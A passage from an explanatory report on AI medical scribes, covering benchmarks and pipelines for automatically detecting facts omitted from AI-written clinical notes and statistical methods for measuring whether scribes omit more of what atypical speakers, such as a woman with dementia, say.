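| Completeness against the transcript | 80% | 80% |
| Completeness against the conversation | 80% | 60% |

The two patients' summaries look equally complete when checked against the transcripts, but their omission rates differ by 20 percentage points when checked against what the patients said. A developer who tested only the summariser could truthfully report no difference between the patients, even though one patient's summary was missing twice as many facts.

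People who check notes against the recording, as the GPs in Moramarco and colleagues' study and the raters in Khan and colleagues' study did, can find this gap if they understand the speaker. But Khan and colleagues excluded patients who were too cognitively impaired to give informed consent, so their ratings don't measure how well the scribe would have recorded what those patients said.

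## Detecting a missing fact automatically

Checking every AI-written note against its recording would take up much of the time a scribe saves. Companies therefore often use an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the note with the transcript and reports errors. In tests, these judges detect most invented or altered statements but detect missing facts little better than chance. They improve if they first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but still miss most omissions.

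### Inserted and deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a score that falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists one that is still there.

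Models were much better at spotting additions than deletions. When the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems, all three models scored about 99.5%. When they deleted lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2%. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a line about Harry Potter also stands out for its subject.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the pieces of text in front of it. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. Claude's average across the three kinds of document rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to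 look, which would help a person too.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But checking a clinical note is harder than comparing two copies of a poem. A note rewords the conversation and rightly leaves most of it out, so the judge has to decide which omissions matter. Marking the gaps for the judge would require already knowing where they are.

### Notes with a known gap

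To test whether a judge notices omissions, researchers need notes that definitely lack a particular fact. Fox and colleagues couldn't rely on clinicians' reference notes for this, because the British notes they audited averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each and the American ones 7.1.

A single model did that audit using a strict standard, and the British notes were brief by design, so the averages may overstate the notes' flaws. But even with half as many discrepancies, the notes would be a poor reference for checking summaries.

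The researchers therefore built their own benchmark from the transcripts. For most of the omissions, the process had five steps:

1. A language model drew up a fact sheet from the transcript without seeing any note. Further model checks looked for unsupported facts, trivia, important gaps and information that could not have come from the transcript.
2. A model corrected the reference note against the transcript and the fact sheet, to produce a "clean" note.
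3. A model located every place where the clean note stated each fact.
4. The researchers made a damaged copy of the note by deleting one fact, either everywhere or only from its main position.
5. Models from two developers checked that the intended text had gone, that nothing else had gone with it and that the note still read naturally. The researchers discarded copies that failed.

The benchmark also includes copies with one added or altered statement, taken from an earlier version. It has 500 pairs of clean and damaged notes. The main test used 495 of them, 293 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement. Of the damaged notes in the omission pairs, 150 had lost the fact entirely, 86 kept a fragment of it, and 57 still stated it somewhere else.

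Models also graded each deleted fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Without written definitions, two models agreed on such grades only slightly more than chance would predict (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two models using written definitions reached 0.66.

### Comparing a pair and flagging a single note

Fox and colleagues evaluated the judges in two ways. In a paired comparison, the judge scores the clean note and its damaged copy separately. The result is the share of pairs in which the damaged copy scores lower, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In single-note detection, the judge either flags a note or doesn't. Its detection rate (the share of damaged notes it flags) can be interpreted only alongside its false-alarm rate (the share of clean notes it flags).

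A judge can do well at picking the more complete of two summaries and still be useless for detecting an omission in a single summary. Suppose it gives 8 out of 10 to the summary that omits Margaret's fall and would have given 9 to one that included it. It would then choose correctly between the two. But the nurse has no complete summary of this visit for comparison, and if the judge gives complete summaries of other visits anything from 7 to 10, she can't tell from an 8 whether a fact is missing.

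The main experiment tested eight designs, all using GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. They combined three choices: whether to check only faithfulness or completeness as well, whether to answer yes or no or give a score out of 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. Paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. These are four of the eight:

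| Design | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Both, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

None of the eight designs was usable on single notes. The design that flagged the most omissions also flagged almost a third of the clean notes. The design with the best paired score flagged notes with omissions only slightly more often than clean ones, and chance could explain the difference.

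The good results for altered statements seem to hold on other data. The best design scored 0.827 on a separate collection of clinical texts whose errors physicians had labelled. The omission results have not been checked on outside data, and Fox and colleagues consider this the main open question about their benchmark.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, though it still scored lower on omissions than on added or altered statements. In the two designs tested on it, its paired scores were 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered statements and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. On single notes, the Gemini judge that scored faithfulness and completeness together flagged 19.9% of those with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones. Single-note detection therefore depends on the model, and newer models may improve on this. Some of Gemini's advantage may come from its extra reasoning, which can't be switched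 off completely.

### Why rewording, voting and optimisation did little

Most changes to the judge made it flag more notes or fewer notes, whether or not a fact was missing. Asking about completeness as well as faithfulness raised both detections and false alarms, while asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both. Combining eight answers improved the paired omission score by only 0.036 on average, perhaps because a judge that misses a gap once tends to miss it again.

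The researchers' company, Composo, already used a faithfulness judge that was instructed not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't improve detection, but adding one to report clinically significant omissions raised it from 13.1% to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, above the 10% that Fox and colleagues regard as the highest acceptable rate for a working system.

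They also tried GEPA, an automated method that tests a prompt on examples, has another model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that do better. On the 20 consultations used to choose between prompts, the best rewrite raised an ordinary judge's paired omission score by 7.3 points. On 47 consultations held out for the final test, the gain was 0.4 points, far smaller than the variation in the judge's scores between runs. Testing only on the consultations used to select the prompt would have suggested an improvement that the final test did not support.

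An earlier GEPA search had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's important facts before checking the note. The prompt did badly at first, with the judge flagging 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of those without. But the researchers had tested every prompt with reasoning switched off, so the judge could not list the facts first.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look for. "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?" does.

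### Listing the facts and checking each one

Schumacher and colleagues had already used this approach in 2023 in MED-OMIT, their score for medical summaries, and they report that its results agreed with those of medical experts. Fox and colleagues tested whether the approach works where ordinary judges fail, and they also tested ways to turn a list of verdicts into a decision about a note.

Their pipeline works like this:

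1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A third model looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The model from step 2 looks again for the absent facts. If it finds one, it must quote the words in the note that state it.
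5. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is still absent.

The rule about critical facts, applied in the last step, caught 20.6% of the omissions with the false-alarm rate held at 2.1%. At the same false-alarm rate and with the same verdicts, flagging notes with a low share of facts present caught 7.6%. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes that share, which averaged 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission.

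The other working version is the GEPA prompt that tells the judge to list the facts first, run with reasoning switched on. It does the listing and checking in one call and scores the note out of 10. Clean notes nearly always got exactly 10, so the researchers flagged anything lower, taking the majority of three runs. On the full benchmark, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
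|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | about $0.05 per run |
| What the flag gives the reader | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Suppose 150 of every 1,000 notes contain an omission and these rates hold. The pipeline would flag about 37 of the 150 and 23 complete notes, while the single prompt would flag about 55 of the 150 and 53 complete notes. A nurse might prefer the pipeline despite its lower detection rate, because "possible fall not recorded" takes much less time to check than a score of 9.

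Other experiments suggest that the pipeline works partly because the judge has a list of facts, but more because it must give a separate verdict on each fact. On the 47 consultations kept for the final test, an ordinary judge had a paired omission score of 0.570. Giving it the pipeline's list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. Switching on reasoning without the list raised it to 0.670, and doing both raised it to 0.699. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact without reasoning, scored 0.786.

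Checking for missing facts can make a detector worse at noticing invented ones. In paired comparisons of added or altered statements, the pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.661, while the single prompt scored 0.978. The coverage score was low because an invention doesn't remove anything from the list. A company using the pipeline would need a separate faithfulness judge.

The pipeline also resembles the process that built the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. Fox and colleagues counter that a crude fact-by-fact method with different prompts scored 0.817 on omissions, but that method also starts by listing facts from the transcript, so it may share the advantage. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline every time. But the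 physician was one of the researchers, and in six cases the pipeline had simply named the fact that the researchers had deleted.

The researchers' commercial interest also matters, because they designed the pipeline they recommend. However, the judge their own company was using scored only 0.518 on omissions, and they released the benchmark for others to check.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

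Both the pipeline and the single prompt fail when the note still states the deleted fact elsewhere. The pipeline caught none of these 57 omissions. The single prompt caught four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

In many of these cases, the note still records the fact, so they are not true omissions. Excluding these cases, the pipeline's detection rate would be 30.5% and the single prompt's 44.1%. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole collection, the remaining statement was under a different heading, where someone reading only one section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

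### Thresholds that fail on real notes

Each damaged note in the benchmark lacks one fact that its clean copy contains. Real notes often lack several, so Fox and colleagues also tested the detectors on 261 notes from their audit of three commercial scribes. The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174.

The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with confirmed omissions and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. The single prompt's rule depended on complete notes scoring exactly 10, but only 55.8% of the notes with no known errors did.

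Some of these apparent false alarms were probably real omissions, because the audit confirmed errors only under a strict standard. Even so, a clinic that had to recheck almost half of its apparently sound notes might soon ignore the flags. Lowering the single prompt's cut-off to flag only notes scoring below 8 reduced false alarms to 5.2%, but also reduced detection to 32.2%. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same notes, so it could do worse on new ones.

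With the original threshold, the single prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A buyer would therefore have to set the threshold for each product using notes that people had already checked. The pipeline flagged 45 real notes with confirmed omissions, and in 34 of them the flag appeared to name the same missing fact as the audit, judging by the words they shared.

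### Other detectors, and a contrary result

Much of the difficulty is deciding which missing facts matter. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to score every sentence of the source for clinical importance and for whether the summary covers it. It then chooses the cut-offs by conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to keep the expected rate of a chosen error below a set limit. This guarantee normally requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, so it might not hold for people with dementia if the labelled examples came from typical patients. *CARE* also uses separate detectors for hallucinations and omissions, which fits Fox and colleagues' finding that a method can be good at detecting one and poor at detecting the other.

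In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead estimate importance from clinicians' past decisions. They trained a model on records of 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences a clinician's summary would reflect. For a new admission, the software picks the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest suspected omissions for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 per summary, compared with 3.32 for a system that used a language model to judge importance.

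Both clinicians confirmed only 2.84 and 0.68 respectively, so they often disagreed about what counts as an omission. The researchers didn't measure how many omissions the software missed, and they included no decoys to test how readily the clinicians would confirm a suggestion. The summaries were of written hospital records, not conversations.

Learning from past summaries is particularly risky for people like Margaret. If clinicians have tended to leave out confused or indirect remarks, the model will learn to treat such remarks as unimportant. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may not contain everything important.

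Ordinary judges have also done badly outside clinical notes. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether medical chatbots' answers to patients were complete. Depending on the model and the instructions, the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at telling incomplete answers from complete ones, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers. Giving the judges examples or more detailed criteria changed how many answers they rejected but not how well they distinguished incomplete answers from complete ones.

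When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of comparisons and entirely different concerns in 30.2%. Their agreement that an answer is incomplete is therefore weak evidence that the judge has found the right omission. A judge could flag Margaret's summary for leaving out her tablet's dose, and a nurse who added the dose might think the summary was complete when a more important fact was still missing.

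Fox and colleagues cite one result in the opposite direction, from a 2026 study of mental health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues, in which the judges' F1 score was higher for omissions than for hallucinations. F1 depends on how common an error is as well as how well a judge recognises it. A judge that flags every answer would have an F1 of 0.89 for omissions if 80% of answers contained one, but only 0.18 for hallucinations if 10% did. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the paired results, but it shows that the choice of measure can change which error appears easier to detect.

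### Facts that never reach the list

All the methods that check facts one by one depend on a list of facts that a model generates from a transcript. The list lacks anything that speech recognition dropped or the model failed to interpret, which could include Margaret's remark about the floor.

Fox and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when building their benchmark. Their first instructions for drawing up fact sheets produced lasting errors in 19 of 57 British consultations, partly because the model recorded garbled speech as definite fact. The revised instructions required clear evidence for every fact that a note had to contain. That is sensible for an answer key, since a judge shouldn't lose marks over a fact that nobody can establish, but a note could then leave out an unclear disclosure and still count as clean.

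In an earlier check, the fact-listing model had recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the researchers listed for consultations they wrote themselves, but scripted consultations are an easy case. The benchmark contains no real patients, so its detection rates don't show how well either version would work for people with dementia or aphasia.

A disclosure that reaches the list may still not trigger a flag, because the pipeline acts only on critical facts. In the written definitions, living alone is an example of a supporting fact when no immediate action depends on it, and "conversational colour" is an example of a peripheral one. "I don't bother with the stairs now" could easily be graded as either. When the pipeline flagged supporting facts too, its detection rate rose to 59.0%, but it also flagged 35.7% of clean notes.

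The summariser and the detector may also make the same mistake. If both are language models trained on similar text, both may misclassify Margaret's remark as small talk, and the detector would then not flag its omission.

It might help if the detector kept a separate list of remarks that it can't interpret or that nobody followed up. It could show Margaret's words to the nurse and request an explanation, without having to infer that Margaret fell. This wouldn't help with speech missing from the transcript, and too many harmless remarks would make the list useless. Someone would have to test the method on conversations with people who speak like Margaret.

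## Measuring whether some speakers lose more than others

To find out whether scribes leave out more of what people like Margaret say, researchers have to compare groups that had the same kind of conversation and conveyed the same facts. Evaluations of scribes in everyday use rarely measure this omission gap. Ekstrom's *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) reviewed six such evaluations, and none compared results by patients' language or demographic group.

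### The matched-speaker test

The researchers start by choosing the summary's purpose, which determines the kinds of fact it has to include. They should do this before making any recordings, because otherwise they might read the summaries and decide that the facts the scribe left out were never needed.

Next, the researchers build the fact sheet from the audio. The listeners should include someone used to the speaker's way of talking, such as a relative or a speech and language therapist, since a stranger may miss the same words as the software. Where possible, the researchers also ask the speaker what they meant. Soon after the visit, someone could play Margaret the part where she talks about the bathroom floor and ask, "What were you telling the nurse there?" The question should be open, because "Did you fall?" might lead her to say yes. No published audit of scribes appears to have asked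 patients what they meant.

Researchers can use the speaker's account to settle what an odd phrase meant, but they shouldn't use it to add facts that never came up. If Margaret now mentions a second fall that she kept from the nurse, it stays off the sheet. A hint that only Margaret could have understood is harder to classify. One workable rule is to list a fact only if the speaker confirms it and most of a small panel of experienced listeners at least suspect it from the recording alone. Researchers should word each fact with the doubt a careful listener would have, writing "possible fall in bathroom at night" even if Margaret confirmed afterwards that she fell. If she has forgotten the visit, they can rely on the panel and mark the fact as unconfirmed.

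Someone then grades each fact's importance before the scribe produces any summaries. Written definitions make the grades more consistent. When two clinicians applied Fox and colleagues' definitions to separate sets of findings, 25 of their 32 grades matched the existing ones and the other seven were one step away.

The speakers in each group have to convey the same facts in comparable conversations. The Dutch test by Hoekman and colleagues is the nearest real example. Two physicians agreed on a reference summary in advance, and the standard and dialect versions of each consultation shared it, so the dialect speaker could not score worse for having given fewer facts. But only four people voiced the ten recordings, so the effect of the dialect cannot be separated from that of an individual voice. A stronger test would use many speakers in each group, match them on age and sex, and give both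 groups the same interviewers.

The researchers run every recording through the whole product, with the same template and the phone in the same place, and keep both the transcripts and the summaries. A scribe may summarize the same recording differently each time, so several runs per recording give a steadier result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that in AI tests generally, repeated runs reduce only this source of variation, so they can't replace testing more speakers.

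Finally, two people mark each fact as captured, partly captured or absent, and a third settles disagreements. They work from the fact sheet and the summary without seeing the transcript, because even a few lines could reveal which group the speaker belongs to. For the same reason, someone should first mask phrases such as "patient has dementia" in the summaries. Hiding this information is practical, since blinded raters scored the notes in the Veterans Health Administration's test of 11 scribes, according to TechTarget.

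Having clinicians write their own notes on the same conversations would also help. Ekstrom points out that manual notes already treat some groups of patients worse than others, so a gap in the AI summaries might be wider or narrower than the gap in manual notes.

### Where to get the speech

No single source of speech can answer every question:

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
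|---|---|---|
| Scripts read by real speakers | The effect of an accent when every word is the same | The effect of word-finding trouble, repetition or hints |
| Synthetic or altered voices | The effect of one change in sound, such as a longer pause | How strongly a real speaker's voice affects the scribe |
| Existing clinical recordings | How well software transcribes real impaired speech | What a care note would omit, if the speakers were only doing test tasks |
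| Real conversations, recorded with consent | What the scribe omits in ordinary use | Why a gap exists, because people have different things to say |

Scripted recordings are suitable for testing accents because people largely keep their accent when they read aloud. For dementia they are unsuitable, since a script supplies what a person with dementia may struggle to find, such as the next word or the order of events. An actor can only imitate the scriptwriter's idea of dementia. Scripted hints have a similar weakness, because the writer already knows what the speaker is hinting at and decides how obvious to make it.

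Scripts can also reproduce the conventions of the place where they were written. The Western simulated consultations that Jaiswal and colleagues examined differed markedly from those described in research on India, where doctors tend to open with a curt "Tell me, what happened?"

Altering a voice may weaken the feature being tested. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 people with heavy regional Mandarin accents and 20 with standard accents. The 67 listeners found the clones easier to understand than the original recordings, and the improvement was larger for the accented speakers. If cloning helps software in the same way, a test with cloned voices would underestimate the effect of an accent. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds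 that simplified synthetic accents may miss the variety among real speakers with the same accent.

Existing recordings contain real impairments but often come from too few speakers. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) combines 61 speech collections in 17 languages. These include 2,057 speakers classed as having dysarthria, but 1,236 of them come from one English collection, and two collections that researchers have long relied on have only 8 and 15. The healthy speakers did not do matched tasks, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of dysarthria with the effect of the task.

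Recordings of people with dementia also often contain test answers instead of conversation. *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment* (2026) uses recordings of 158 German speakers naming objects, reading out numbers and recalling lists during dementia screening. Some wore masks or spoke strong dialects, so the sound is realistic, but these answers can't be used to write a care note.

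For dementia and indirect speech, researchers need real conversations. They could still match the facts by recording Margaret's visit, building the fact sheet from it, and asking a woman of similar age without dementia to convey the same facts to the same nurse in her own words. The comparison would be imperfect because someone working from a list may be more orderly than an ordinary patient, which would exaggerate the gap, and the nurse might repeat Margaret's answers more often than the other woman's, which would reduce it. People with aphasia, a stammer or dysarthria could often take part more simply, by telling an unscripted story from pictures or a list of facts.

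### Consent and capacity

A person with a dementia diagnosis may still be able to consent to research. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions and treats capacity as specific to each decision. A person has capacity if, with suitable help, they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Margaret might be able to agree to have one visit recorded if a researcher explained it in short sentences at her best time of day, then checked again just before the visit.

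If she could not, the Act would still allow her to take part under strict conditions. An approved ethics committee would have to agree that the research concerned her condition or its care, and that it would be less effective if limited to people who can consent. The researchers would also have to consult someone who knows her, such as Ruth, about what she would want, and stop if Margaret appeared to object. A committee might reasonably ask whether a test of note-taking software counts as research into dementia care. But if researchers leave out everyone who lacks capacity, their results won't cover the people least able to correct a note.

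Agreeing to be recorded also doesn't mean agreeing to have the recording shared. A voice can identify someone, and a recording of a home visit contains other people's voices, so Ruth and the nurse would also have to agree. Muller and colleagues hold participants' own consent records for only a few of their 61 collections. Open licences cover only 10.5% of the speakers in the collections that include dysarthric speakers. A new study could avoid some of these limits by asking separately for permission to make the recording, send it to the scribe's vendor, keep it and share it with other researchers.

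### A worked example

Suppose typical and atypical speakers each convey 1,000 facts in 40 conversations, and researchers follow every fact through the transcript to the summary. A fact counts as lost only if it is absent. The numbers are invented:

| | Typical speakers | Atypical speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts conveyed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost in the transcript | 40 | 120 |
| Facts that reach the summariser | 960 | 880 |
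| Lost in the summary | 96 (10%) | 132 (15%) |
| Lost in total | 136 | 252 |
| Omission rate | 13.6% | 25.2% |

The omission gap is 25.2 − 13.6 = 11.6 percentage points. To see how much of it comes from speech recognition, suppose the summariser had treated both groups alike and dropped 10% of the facts in the atypical speakers' transcripts:

Facts lost = 120 + (10% of 880) = 208, or 20.8%

Recognition's share of the gap = 20.8 − 13.6 = 7.2 points

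Selection's share of the gap = 25.2 − 20.8 = 4.4 points

A vendor that fixed only the summariser would therefore leave most of this gap. Ekstrom proposes auditing scribes in a similar order, from word error rates to speaker labels to omissions. Counting facts at every stage is useful because the losses from each stage then add up to the total.

The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation, because a fact lost in the transcript can't be lost again in the summary. If the researchers instead applied the atypical speakers' 15% selection loss to the typical speakers' transcripts, recognition would account for 6.8 points and selection for 4.8. The order hardly matters with numbers like these, but a report should state which calculation it used.

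The 4.4 points also have more than one possible cause. The summariser may have dropped facts because the atypical speakers stated them indirectly, or because the transcripts kept each fact but garbled the words around it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by having people correct the transcripts and running the summariser again. If its selection loss falls from 15% to 10%, the garbled wording was responsible. If it stays at 15%, better speech recognition won't fix the problem.

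The summariser might also respond to a label, such as a recorded diagnosis. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found an effect of this kind in AI-written explanations. Coverage and tone differed between social groups mainly because of whether the prompt disclosed the person's group, and which group it was. Differences in factual errors came instead from the information the models had to explain.

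### How precise the gap is

Facts from the same conversation tend to be lost together. If the phone is under a newspaper, the scribe may miss Margaret's fall, her dizziness and her new tablets. A thousand facts from 40 conversations therefore provide less information than a thousand facts from a thousand conversations. If each fact's loss were independent, the 95% interval around the gap would be plus or minus 3.4 points, but this clustering makes it wider.

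Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of facts per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between facts in the same conversation, where 0 means that they are lost independently and 1 means that the scribe loses all of them or none. With 25 facts and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Each group's 1,000 facts are then worth only about 455 independent ones. Treating the two groups as independent of each other, the interval is:

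Standard error = √[2.2 × (0.136 × 0.864 + 0.252 × 0.748) / 1,000] = 0.026

95% interval = 11.6 ± (1.96 × 2.6) = 11.6 ± 5.1 points

The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.5 to 16.7 points. This range is enough to establish that there is a gap, but it is too wide to tell whether the gap is moderate or large. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* had only five conversations for each accent, and with groups of that size the same calculation would give a margin of plus or minus 14 points.

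The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. According to the educational paper, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, which in this example would give a margin of 3.4 to 8.3 points either side of the estimate. But Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same maths question, and less than 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project. Qiu also showed that researchers can use a small pilot to predict fairly accurately how much precision a test will lose to such correlations.

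The number of speakers matters just as much. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next, compared with 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. Similarly, researchers learn less from 40 conversations with 10 people in each group than from 40 conversations with 40 people. If the correlation of 0.05 held across everything a person said, having only 10 speakers per group would widen the interval from about 5 points either side to more than 8.

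Recording longer conversations is therefore a poor way to improve precision. Doubling the facts in each conversation from 25 to 50 would narrow the interval only from 5.1 points to 4.5, whereas doubling the number of conversations would narrow it to 3.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, researchers would need about 75 conversations per group. These figures are slightly optimistic, because standard formulas usually give intervals that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) demonstrates this problem.

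Pairing can help. If each typical speaker's conversation has an atypical counterpart with the same facts, some pairs will be hard for both speakers, perhaps because the story involves four medicines with similar names. Comparing within pairs removes this shared difficulty. Miller gives the formula, where r is the correlation between the paired results:

Paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

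The gap in the example stays at 11.6 points, but if the omission rates in paired conversations had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would shrink from 5.1 points either side to 3.6, about as much as if the number of conversations doubled. (Miller's example gives a one-third reduction in variance for this correlation, but the formula gives a half.) If the correlation were zero, pairing would not narrow the interval. To benefit from pairing, researchers have to analyse the 40 paired differences rather than treat the two groups as unrelated.

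### When a detector does the scoring

People could score the 80 summaries in this test by hand. A larger test, or monthly monitoring of a hospital's scribe, would probably need an automatic detector. Detectors make mistakes, and the previous section gives figures for how many omissions they miss.

If researchers know how often a detector errs, they can correct the overall rate. Epidemiologists developed the formula for imperfect medical tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for AI judges:

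True rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector checks every fact and flags 80% of those missing from the summary and 5% of those recorded in it. For the typical speakers in the example, it would flag 80% of the 136 missing facts and 5% of the 864 recorded ones, or 152 facts in all (15.2%). The formula recovers the true rate: (15.2 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 13.6%. For the atypical speakers, the detector would flag 23.9%, and the formula gives 25.2%.

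Without the correction, the gap would appear to be 8.7 points instead of 11.6. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that when a classifier's error rates are the same in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that factor is 0.75. According to the paper, this makes it too easy to conclude that a difference is below some acceptable limit. For example, a vendor that promised a gap under 10 points would wrongly appear to have kept its promise.

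A more serious problem arises if the detector misses more omissions in atypical speech, as it may when facts are worded indirectly or missing from the transcript. Suppose it catches only 45% of the atypical speakers' missing facts. It would then flag 15.1% of their facts, compared with 15.2% for the typical speakers, and the gap would disappear. Applying the formula with the typical speakers' detection rate still gives similar omission rates, 13.4% for atypical speakers and 13.6% for typical speakers. The formula needs a detection rate measured on atypical speakers to recover their true rate of 25.2%.

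*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind when AI judges marked biology answers by two language models. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The study compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of speakers.

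Unequal false alarms can make it look as if the scribe omits more for one group when it doesn't. Suppose the scribe omits 13.6% of facts for both groups, but the detector wrongly flags 15% of the facts recorded for atypical speakers, perhaps because it doesn't match "possible fall" to Margaret's words about the floor. It would then flag 23.8% of their facts, almost the same as when the gap was real. We can't tell the two situations apart from the flagged rates alone.

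Researchers therefore need to check a sample of facts by hand for each group. Estimating error rates from a sample adds uncertainty, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes in its intervals. In the example, correcting for the errors would widen the interval from 5.1 points either side to 6.8 even if the error rates were known perfectly. If the researchers estimated those rates from 100 missing and 100 recorded facts per group, the interval under the paper's formula would widen to about 10 points either side, and the 11.6-point gap would barely be distinguishable from zero. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because the summaries record most of the facts, so it would make sense to check more recorded facts than missing ones.

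*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, describes a practical way to calculate such an interval. The researchers applied the correction 10,000 times, each time using a random set of whole papers from their sample and slightly different values for the classifier's error rates. The interval was the middle 95% of the results. Researchers testing scribes could draw whole conversations in the same way, or draw speakers and include all of each speaker's conversations.

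The error rates must refer to the same unit as the flagged rate. A detector that flags 37% of the notes that contain an omission doesn't necessarily flag 37% of missing facts, so researchers can't use the first figure in a formula that needs the second. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated customer transactions, acknowledges such a mismatch and treats its corrected rates as only a rough illustration. It also describes a judge that flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained defects, and no formula can turn that zero into a useful estimate.

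### Importance, the worst-served group and hallucinations

Weighting facts by importance can change the gap between groups. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 facts in the example are critical, and the scribe omits 5 of them for typical speakers and 30 for atypical speakers. The gap for critical facts is 25 points, more than twice the overall gap. Counting each critical fact as ten routine ones would give weighted omission rates of 9.5% and 27.5%, a gap of 18 points. The factor of ten is arbitrary, so evaluators should also report the rate for critical facts separately. That rate will be less precise, at about plus or minus 10 points here, because each conversation contains only two or three critical facts.

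"Atypical speakers" is also too broad a category for the main result. If half of the 40 atypical conversations involve people with an unfamiliar accent and half involve people with aphasia, the average of 25.2% could come from rates of 15.2% and 35.2%. The scribe would then be nearly as good for the accented speakers as for typical ones, and much worse for those with aphasia. Researchers should report the rate for each group and highlight the group with the highest rate.

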